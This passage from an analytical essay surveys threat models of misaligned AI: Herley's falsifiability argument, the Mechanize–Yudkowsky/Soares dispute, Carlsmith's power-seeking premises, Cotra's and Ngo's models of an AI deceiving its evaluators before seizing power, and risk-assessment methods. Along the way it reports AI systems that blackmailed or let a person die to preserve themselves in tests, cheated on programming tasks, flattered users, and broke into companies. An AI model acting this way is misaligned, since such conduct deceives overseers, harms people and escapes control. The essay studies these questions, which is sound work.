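A register depends on companies reporting incidents, which they may not do for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Workshop participants proposed the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. NASA runs the system, which was set up because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. The participants wanted a similar body for AI, independent of both government and industry, and suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. MITRE already has a site where companies can confidentially report attacks involving AI.

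*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes two purposes of incident reporting in other dangerous industries, learning and accountability. These can conflict, because confidentiality may encourage frank reports but also keeps the public from finding out who was at fault. American aviation uses confidential reports, but the law also requires the industry to report accidents and incidents to its regulator.

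AI developers now have some legal duties of this kind. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the espionage campaign even if the law had been in force. For misuse, the definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing Anthropic published about the campaign comes close to the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage.

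New York's RAISE Act also requires reports within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code of practice, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

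California's first official summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so there are no state totals yet to compare with Miessler's. The summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may have too little detail to test an assumption about any one step of an attack.

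## Can a threat model be proved wrong? Herley on passwords and the dispute over misalignment

An incident report can show that a defence failed, but a year without incidents can't show that it works, because the attack that beats it may still come. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, argued from this that nobody can ever show a defence to be unnecessary, so much of the usual security advice could be wrong without anyone finding out. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, and Herley thinks many claims in computer security fail this test.

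### Six characters for fifteen years

Herley used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Most experts would call that password insecure. They would be proved right if somebody guessed it tomorrow, but they may still be right if nobody does, because somebody could guess it the day after.

The argument starts from what people mean by "secure", which is that certain bad things will never happen. People can learn that a system is insecure by seeing one of those things happen, but no observation can show them that it is secure, because one could still happen later.

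This has different effects on two claims that sound alike:

- Sufficient: any random password of more than 40 characters is safe from guessing.
- Necessary: a password is safe from guessing only if it is random and has more than 40 characters.

One correct guess of a 41-character password would refute the claim that 41 characters are enough. Nobody can refute the claim that 41 characters are necessary, because that would require showing that a shorter password is safe, and nobody can know that a password is safe. Years without a successful guess are equally consistent with both claims, so experts can easily go from saying that a precaution is enough to saying that it is required.

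Herley considers two ways around this problem. One is for experts to define security as meeting a list of goals, perhaps taken from a threat model, and then check whether a system meets them. An attacker who got in by a route nobody listed would prove that the goals weren't enough, but no observation could prove that one of them was unnecessary.

Experts could also try to prove mathematically that harm is impossible, but any such proof needs assumptions about attackers. A successful attack can disprove the assumption that attackers can't do a certain calculation. No observation can disprove the assumption that attackers can steal a company's file of scrambled passwords, because attackers who haven't stolen the file might do so later.

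A threat model can contain both claims that an observation could refute and claims that none could. Lockheed Martin's claim that an intruder must complete all seven stages is about what an attack needs, so one intruder who skips a stage refutes it. Likewise, an AI company's claim that nobody could carry out a certain attack using a model below its capability threshold would be refuted if someone did. But no observation can refute the company's claim that a particular safeguard is indispensable.

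### Rules that pile up

If nobody can show that a defence is unnecessary, people will never have grounds to drop it. They will keep adding rules in response to new attacks, or even imagined ones, and the useless rules will stay.

Organisations tell computer users to choose long, strong passwords containing certain characters, use a different one for every account, change them regularly and never write them down. Herley could find none that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes or with a testable claim. The US Department of Homeland Security's emergency response team called its recommendations "tips", which avoids making a claim. The advice may still be good, but nobody is getting feedback on whether it is.

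Nobody could follow all the password advice. Suppose somebody has 100 accounts, each with its own random 40-bit password, so a guesser faces about a trillion equally likely possibilities for each one. The passwords contain 4,000 random bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account adds about 525 more. Memorising all this would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Using a separate password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from affecting the others, but experts who call it necessary are demanding something impossible.

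Herley worries less about wasted effort when the work is done only once, as when programmers formally verify a piece of software, than when it takes up people's time every day, as passwords do.

The other consequence is that experts have no systematic way to rank defences. They could rank them if they justified each one by how much it reduced the number of hijacked accounts, but when each defence rests on a different untestable assumption, they can only argue about which assumption sounds more plausible. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly on which advice to ordinary users was important.

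Herley's lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) has a smaller example, the dots that hide a password as someone types it. In June 2009 Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to remove them. A week later, after a furious argument online, he decided he had probably been wrong. Herley asks why such a simple question is so hard to answer.

### Deadlines, trials and lifeboats

A claim about security can be proved wrong if it has a deadline. Waiting can never disprove "somebody will guess this password", but adding "within a year" makes the claim false if a year passes and nobody has guessed it. A claim about measured outcomes can also be tested. If an expert predicts that people who change their passwords regularly will have fewer accounts hijacked next year, a large trial that finds no difference counts against the prediction.

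Experts more often say that a measure "improves security", without saying what anyone should expect to see. Herley accepts that better outcomes would establish such a claim and that worse ones would refute it. But if a trial finds no difference, supporters of the measure have three possible excuses, each of which is sometimes correct:

- The measure is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks.
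- Attackers currently have an easier route. Few will bother to look over people's shoulders while guessing passwords still works.
- The attack is too rare for the trial to detect a difference.

Defences against rare attacks are very hard to test. Suppose an attack affects one user in a million each year and a defence halves that risk. In a one-year trial with a million people in each group, researchers would expect only one victim without the defence, too few to show whether it works. With ten million people in each group for three years, they would expect about 30 victims without the defence and 15 with it, and only then would the difference start to look unlikely to be due to chance.

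Herley's partial solution is to state beforehand the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. Lifeboats should save lives when ships sink, so researchers should compare ships that sank with and without lifeboats. The conditions have to be definite, because if a defence is supposed to be necessary against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can explain away every disappointing trial by saying the attackers weren't motivated enough.

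Nobody can run such a trial on an AI catastrophe, but trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers can meet Herley's condition if the researchers say in advance what result would change their minds.

### Schneier's reply and the philosophers' objections

Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that nobody can declare a code unbreakable and that airports find it easier to add a check than to remove one. But he argued that people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this often depends more on judgment than on science.

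Jeff Martin, a reader of Schneier's blog, described a defence that companies did relax. When self-spreading worms were common, companies rushed to patch any flaw that a worm could use. Once criminals turned to making money and worms became rare, companies returned those flaws to the ordinary patching schedule. This shows that security rules can be dropped. Companies had to estimate the size of the risk and decide that emergency patching was no longer worth the trouble, but they didn't have to prove that it was unnecessary.

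Herley replied under the same post, agreeing that people should talk much more about outcomes and cost-effectiveness. The difficulty, in Herley's view, is that a claim that something is necessary often outweighs the lack of any visible benefit.

Herley and van Oorschot widened the argument in their 2017 paper *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being contradicted by observation. They warned that a mathematical proof guarantees nothing about a real system, because only observation can show how well the mathematics fits. For the same reason, they would judge a model by its predictions rather than by how reasonable its assumptions look. For example, a model that ignores air resistance predicts the fall of a brick well but the fall of a feather badly.

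This is a useful warning about quantitative models of AI risk, because experts can usually inspect the models' assumptions long before anyone can check their predictions. But Herley and van Oorschot concede that falsifiability doesn't settle every question. Popper, for example, once called Darwinism untestable and later retracted the claim.

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue that falsifiability is an outdated standard. They note that philosophers of science have largely moved on from Popper, whose account gives little help with designing reliable observations. They prefer to ask when evidence justifies a conclusion, what mechanism explains an event, and what happens when somebody intervenes. They think security researchers already practise a kind of science, and that it is more useful to ask why its results are unsatisfactory.

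They are probably right that falsifiability is a poor way to decide what counts as science. But that doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether to change a password every month. If no trial, mechanism or intervention could give evidence for or against the advice, it is hard to defend under the newer philosophy too.

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that nobody can guarantee a real system's security and proposes learning from each failure. For example, researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, would keep secrets secret. Four years later, the Spectre attack broke that guarantee by exploiting small differences in how long operations took, which the proof had not covered. Böhme would have researchers repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, then look for the next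 flaw.

This is a sensible way to improve a threat model because a missed attack shows where the model was incomplete. However, it corrects only claims that defences are sufficient. People add something after each failure, so Herley's worry about rules that never go away still applies.

### Mechanize against Yudkowsky and Soares

The company Mechanize builds simulated work environments for training AI and aims in the long term to automate all work. Its three founders have many critics who fear that efforts like this will end in disaster. In November 2025 the founders replied to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

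Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In their view, developers can practise only on systems too weak to do this, but the methods they develop have to work the first time on a system that could.

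In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has passed some test on existing systems. They don't demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable".

They also complain that good behaviour never seems to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its aims, because its developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office, which is logically possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

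Barnett and colleagues' harshest charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. They call this method closer to theology than science.

The founders of Mechanize have a financial interest in people not believing the book, which is a reason to check their account of it but doesn't refute their criticism.

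### Replies to Mechanize

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. argues that the absence of plots by AIs is weak evidence, because no known AI could take over or survive without people, and an AI that understood this might not try. S.K. adds that the leading systems can probably tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

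A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that people have to rely partly on logical argument, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. The commenter adds that when researchers do produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, even though it was meant only to show that the behaviour was possible. If sceptics reject arguments for lacking experimental support and then dismiss the experiments as contrived, their own position becomes hard to refute.

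The best reply is older than the essay, because people had already accused MIRI of making unfalsifiable claims. Its defenders answered that evidence can only distinguish between rival views where they predict different things. For example, three observers might watch a dog in a burning room. One expects the fire to go out, another expects it to grow and kill the dog, and the third expects it to grow but somehow leave the dog unharmed. If the fire grows, the first observer is wrong, but nobody can tell which of the other two is right until very late. Until then, neither can accuse the other of being unfalsifiable without facing the same accusation.

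In the same way, people who expected advanced AI to lead to disaster made predictions that many others rejected, for instance that general AI would arrive within decades and act on its own. When those predictions came true, this did not count against the view of somebody who had also made them but expected a good outcome.

Critics reasonably replied that somebody who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of doom ought to be able to predict something unusual that will happen before then. Similarly, if an astronomer predicts that an asteroid will destroy the Earth, people will want to know where in the sky to look before they take shelter.

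The symmetry between the two sides is also imperfect. "AI will kill everyone some day" has no deadline, so, like "somebody will guess this password", it can be proved right but never wrong, whereas "AI will never kill everyone" could be proved wrong at any time.

Taken literally, though, the book's title is a conditional claim that can be falsified. If a company builds a superintelligence with present methods and people are still flourishing years later, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. But that observation would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

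How much quiet years count against a pessimistic theory depends on when the theory predicts an attempt. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a 10% chance each year that people will catch an AI in a serious attempt to seize power, and an optimistic theory gives 1%. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of the pessimistic theory to about 38% after five years in which nobody catches such an attempt. But if the pessimists expect no attempt until an AI is strong enough to win, both theories may make those five years equally likely, in which case the probability stays at 50%.

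So the charge of unfalsifiability is only partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim could turn out to be false, but they have drawn few predictions from it that people could check in time. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of the claim, but a much weaker reason to be confident that AI will be safe.

### Claims that evidence can contradict

Some claims about misalignment are easier to test than the prediction that everyone will die. One is that present training methods reliably give an AI the aims its developers intended. The cases Yudkowsky and Soares list in their online appendix, mostly from 2025, are strong evidence against it. In tests, AI systems resorted to blackmail or chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. In ordinary use, one system regularly cheated on programming tasks, and another began flattering people excessively after an update.

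Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien drives. S.K. responds that chatbots from two companies became preoccupied with spirals, which is hard to call a normal human drive. But neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien, so both can claim much of the same evidence as support. Whether the drives are alien also matters less than the argument suggests, since an AI with ordinary human selfishness and enormous power would be dangerous too.

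Another testable claim is that an AI will pursue whatever its training rewards, even where that differs from what its developers wanted. Evidence has supported this claim, but it doesn't favour MIRI over its critics. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points to a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Researchers therefore knew about the problem before MIRI existed, and Barnett and colleagues themselves list it among the plausible risks of future AI.

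Evidence about flattery fits the same pattern. S.K. cites an investigation from August 2025 in which Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose later training did not reward pleasing people, was the least likely of the models tested to encourage users' delusions. It also did best on a separate test of flattery, although Kimi K2 also played the user in that test. These results are consistent both with Barnett and colleagues' view that developers get what they train for and with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters that developers often reward the wrong thing.

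The two sides differ more clearly over whether developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. Barnett and colleagues say developers can, and point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect a long period in which AI is strong enough to resist control sometimes but not always, which would let people see what goes wrong and correct it. Yudkowsky has predicted that companies may well get AI-induced delusions under control, but with patches that hide the strangeness.

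These predictions could be tested against each other before any catastrophe. Fixes that also worked in situations the developers hadn't tested would favour Barnett and colleagues, while problems that kept returning in forms that were harder to detect would favour Yudkowsky. Developers noticed the failures of 2025, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but only after training had produced them, so those failures don't settle the dispute.

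Findings from 2026 have weakened one reply to Mechanize, in which S.K. attributed the lack of takeover attempts to AI being too weak to succeed. The OpenAI systems that beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range are still far from able to take over the world, but they could attempt many lesser harms, so their good behaviour should count as stronger evidence against misalignment than a weaker system's would. Harmful behaviour also needs careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company, apparently because it mistook the company for its intended target. An AI that makes such a mistake may be dangerous without having aims of its own.

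The claim that an AI will hide its aims until it can win remains the hardest to test, because it predicts that the AI will behave well for now. Researchers could check it by reading an AI's aims from its internal workings, but S.K., summarising the book, says existing techniques are far from good enough.

Two commenters on the Mechanize essay tried to settle part of the disagreement with a bet. One thought AI would quite possibly have killed everyone or created limitless abundance by about 2035, and winning money would be pointless in either case. So they discussed having the sceptic pay $1,000 immediately and get back $2,000, adjusted for the rise in global share prices, if neither had happened by the end of 2034. The other commenter was interested but put off agreeing the terms.

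## Carlsmith's six premises and later step-by-step models of misalignment

Mechanize's founders wanted a pessimistic theory that people could check before it was too late. More than four years earlier, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) had split the case for pessimism into steps, given each a probability, and set a deadline of 2070 for all of them. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with existential risk, and finished the report in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

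Carlsmith's central idea is that an AI that plans ahead has a reason to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. A misaligned AI of this sort would work against the people who wanted to stop it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Six premises and their product

The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems make plans and carry them out, using a model of the world. Systems are strategically aware if that model represents fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

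| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
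| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying them is legitimate, as it is for the stages of a kill chain.

Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt his own premises. Companies might do most work with collections of specialised systems, none of which plans. Developers might catch most dangerous tendencies in testing, and only some kinds of AI would have a motive to pretend to be safe. He also expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the problem, before any failures cost a trillion dollars (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). These could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements,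 much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power.

Carlsmith treated these figures as tentative. When he used the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The report therefore estimates the size of the risk and doesn't just rank it, but the estimate is very unstable.

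In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from the note which of them he had changed his mind about.

### The same answer for opposite reasons

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published comments from twelve of them. One reviewer put the overall risk at 0.00002% and another at more than 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The table gives some of the estimates, in percent.

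| | APS systems possible | Strong incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
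| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (median, May 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 but thought that misaligned ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer thought the systems were nearly certain to be possible but expected people to prevent the damage. If it became certain that somebody could build them, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would hardly move. The main advantage of splitting up the argument is that it shows this disagreement, since the two would have appeared to agree if each had given only the final 2%.

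Thorstad, who gave the lowest of these estimates, wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Some researchers have tried to provide one using mathematical theorems about agents with a wide variety of goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges that many of those theorems face.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether companies would build such systems and whether they could align them, but much less worried about what would happen next. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority.

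### Whether six steps are too many

Several reviewers suspected that the six-step format itself pushed the answer down. Carlsmith had listed three ways in which that could happen:

- People may find it hard to imagine what they would have learned by the time the earlier premises came true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are.
- People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Somebody who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% out of six premises, however strong the case.
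- The catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the last point. He treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He replies to the other points that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do depend on many conditions. He also reworked the argument with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to the six-premise version.

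The reviewers' figures show signs of a real effect. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. But Kokotajlo may have been counting catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, and multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' products.

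Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave more than 77%, used three premises instead of six and assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspects that the bias makes even this answer too low. But Soares also thinks the gap between 5% and 77% must reflect real disagreement about the world, because it is too wide to come mainly from differences in method.

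One such disagreement is about which outcome to break into steps. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for humanity to lose power, but Soares thinks it makes more sense to list what must go right for humanity to survive. If survival required six successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 26%. Multiplying steps lowers the probability of whichever outcome the writer breaks down, and the multiplication doesn't show which outcome that should be.

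### What has happened since 2021

Events have provided the most direct evidence about the first two premises. Carlsmith named hacking as one of the tasks that bring power, and OpenAI's systems have since broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network without human help. It is harder to judge whether these systems understand what they could gain from power over people. Still, Carlsmith's 35% chance that nobody would be able to build an APS system by 2070 now looks far too high. Companies also sell agents such as Claude Code that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is little doubt that they have an incentive to build AI that plans.

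Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the product from 5% to about 10%. But the other four should probably change too. When Carlsmith put the difficulty of alignment at 40%, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress, and developers may have had much less time than that. Soares would likewise have given humanity much better odds if powerful AI weren't going to arrive until after 2070.

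The misbehaviour reported in 2025 is relevant to the alignment premise but doesn't settle it. One AI system that regularly cheated on programming tasks was attractive enough for its developer to release, which fits Carlsmith's description of a flawed system that people deploy anyway, but cheating on a task isn't the same as seeking power. No misaligned AI has caused anything like a trillion dollars of damage, and the last two premises remain untested.

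### How anyone would come to build it

In *Threat Model Literature Review* (November 2022), researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) reviewed Carlsmith's report alongside other threat models. The first weakness they listed was that the report had no "development model", meaning an account of how anyone would come to build an APS system. They found it hard to assess the 65% estimate or derive specific research questions without one. They also thought Carlsmith had said too little about why such a system would seek power by default and had ignored recent progress in machine learning.

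The omission was partly deliberate. Carlsmith took the 65% from expert opinion and other investigations at Open Philanthropy, and said he wasn't going to argue for it. The DeepMind researchers were judging threat models by how well the models helped in choosing research projects. Their criticism is fair for that purpose, and they credited Carlsmith's premises with showing where people disagree.

They reviewed two other models that describe the training in much more detail. In Ajeya Cotra's, a company trains an AI called Alex on large amounts of data, then on human feedback across many tasks. Cotra assumes that companies are racing one another, that this method is enough to produce very powerful AI, and that the company takes only basic precautions. The rest follows in five steps:

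1. The company trains Alex to be competent and to behave safely, as far as human evaluators can tell.
2. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue long-term goals.
3. Alex comes to understand that it is an AI, how its developers are training it, and how its evaluators think.
4. While people are in control, Alex behaves well because that earns a better score.
5. When their control slips, Alex seeks power.

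Richard Ngo's model has three phases. An AI first learns to plan towards goals, then uses its knowledge of its own situation to pursue misaligned goals deceptively, and finally keeps pursuing them in work that people can't supervise. Training rewards honesty and obedience, but it may also reward sounding persuasive or acquiring resources. People can train away these last two habits only while they can spot them.

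The DeepMind researchers thought Cotra had made a strong case under pessimistic but plausible assumptions. They complained that Ngo gave no clear reason for the order of his phases, and that some of the technical details might become outdated. Any model this detailed runs that risk, but the detail also lets researchers look for the early steps before the later ones happen. For instance, both models predict that AI will come to understand its own situation, and the leading systems can now probably tell when somebody is testing them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also makes this awareness a separate precondition, but otherwise stays close to Carlsmith's premises.

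DeepMind's companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, suggested that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes imply. But researchers who agree may share the same mistakes, as may risk models that agree.

By 2025 Google DeepMind had published a development model of its own. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They state four main assumptions:

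- Nothing fundamental stops AI from going beyond human ability.
- Very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- AI that automates research could make progress much faster.
- Abilities won't jump suddenly unless the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, do too.

The paper states how each assumption affects the safety plan. For example, it assumes that AI will advance without sudden jumps, so the plan is to test safety methods on each generation of AI and fix what fails. If a jump did occur, readers would know which part of the plan to distrust. They couldn't trace an error in Carlsmith's 65% estimate in the same way, because his report doesn't give the reasoning behind it.

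### Aspects, pathways and bands

All these models follow one story or a few similar ones. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and try to cover a much wider range of risks, including misuse and accidents.

Those methods need a lot of adapting, because nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates. Its developers also keep changing it, and it may meet its objectives in ways they never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

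Their assessor therefore starts from "aspects" of the system, which fall into four broad categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor considers what could go wrong if the AI is good at something or bad at it, and how the aspects might combine. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, may matter more in an AI that can also place orders with suppliers.

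Going through an index should reveal dangers that nobody was discussing. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers.

The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. They work forwards from an aspect of an AI system, such as an agent's access to a company's email, to the harms it could lead to. They also work backwards from a harm, such as a long power cut, to the aspects of an AI system that could bring it about. An attack tree works only backwards from the attacker's goal, so its makers can't use it to find a harm they didn't think to put at the root.

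For each pathway, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in wide bands, typically covering a factor of ten, because there is no record of past catastrophes to calculate narrower ones from. If an event has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 1 and 100 a year. A regulator whose limit was 1,000 deaths a year could use that estimate, but it wouldn't help one whose limit was 10, which falls inside the range. Because the bands have units, the assessor can combine them into totals for a final report card, which wouldn't be valid with grades like "moderate" and "high".

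The assessor also has to write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues object that assessors of AI systems often leave their assumptions unstated, even though one false assumption can invalidate the whole assessment.

Assessors using the index can still miss pathways, and specialists still have to guess many of the values. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin for dangers that nobody has foreseen, but there is no obvious way to calculate its size. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible" in their workshop report. Wisakanto co-wrote that report, however, so an independent group's results with the method would be better evidence.

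### Pathways without probabilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also traces pathways but doesn't try to quantify them. It covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin objects that most writing about extinction from AI is vague about how today's systems could become that dangerous.

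For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example and compares it with a historical case. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

Chin also describes every risk along seven dimensions, including whether anybody intends the harm, whether it comes from the AI's competence or its failures, and whether people or AI systems cause it. Each answer points to general defences. For instance, a company can check who its customers are to guard against intentional harm, but this would do little about accidents.

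Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" to "threat modeling" because the latter implies an attacker, and not every AI risk has one. This probably matters most for gradual loss of control. If people hand over decisions a few at a time, there may be no attacker to identify and no single stage to block.

A flowchart suits some of the six risks better than others. Chin distinguishes harms that unfold in a linear sequence from those that arise through feedback loops and cascading failures, and recommends different analytical techniques for the second kind. Kill chains and Carlsmith's premises have the same limitation as flowcharts because they also put events in a single order.

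Because Chin gives no probabilities, the flowcharts can't show which risk is largest or whether any of them is tolerable. They are better suited to finding places to intervene. Carlsmith's report gives an overall probability, but its steps are so broad that a developer would struggle to derive a specific safeguard from a premise like "it will be much harder to build" safe systems.

### A catalogue without incidents

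Modellers of cyberattacks can take their steps from ATT&CK, so two teams can mean the same thing by "lateral movement". Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for loss of control. Anyone who models it has to invent the steps, and Cotra's five, Ngo's three and Carlsmith's six don't correspond to one another. The workshop participants thought that shared components could make risk models easier to compare and avoid duplicated work, but people would have to agree on the categories and keep them up to date.

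Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, published in July 2026, includes a catalogue of hypothetical rogue-AI tactics based on ATT&CK. Such a catalogue can provide a shared vocabulary, but it does not draw on reported attacks as ATT&CK does.

Shah and colleagues give a good reason for not waiting for incidents, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Developers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that AI can cause them. A developer who added a behaviour to the list only after an AI had escaped control would be too late. But Shah and colleagues give priority to risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and leave more speculative ones for later. The same rule would keep a catalogue from growing without limit.

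Hypothetical entries in a catalogue can support the claim that an AI with certain abilities and access could behave in a certain way, and that a particular defence would or wouldn't detect it, but not that any AI is inclined to behave that way. As with ATT&CK and ATLAS, the number of entries doesn't show how common or harmful the behaviour would be.

Coverage figures for a list of hypothetical techniques would be even less informative than they are for ATT&CK, which is drawn largely from real attacks. A company that can detect 90% of the hypothetical techniques has shown that it is ready for most of what the compilers imagined, but a real misaligned AI might do something else, especially if the compilers were picturing a human hacker.

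Evidence can strengthen an entry. If researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, the entry has the same standing as those that ATLAS labels "demonstrated", and if the behaviour happens in ordinary use, the entry records an observation, like most of those in ATT&CK. Evidence that would justify removing an entry is much harder to get. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers who fail to get an AI to do something haven't shown that it can't, because they may not have drawn out its full abilities. Years without an incident wouldn't justify deleting the entry either, for the reason Herley gave about password rules.

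A narrower claim would be easier to test. Researchers could predict that a particular AI system, with specified tools and a fixed number of attempts, will switch off its own monitoring. If it fails every time, their prediction was wrong, but a later system might still succeed.

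## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a test of misalignment models

Until July 2026, most evidence of misalignment came from laboratory tests and fairly minor misbehaviour. That month, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

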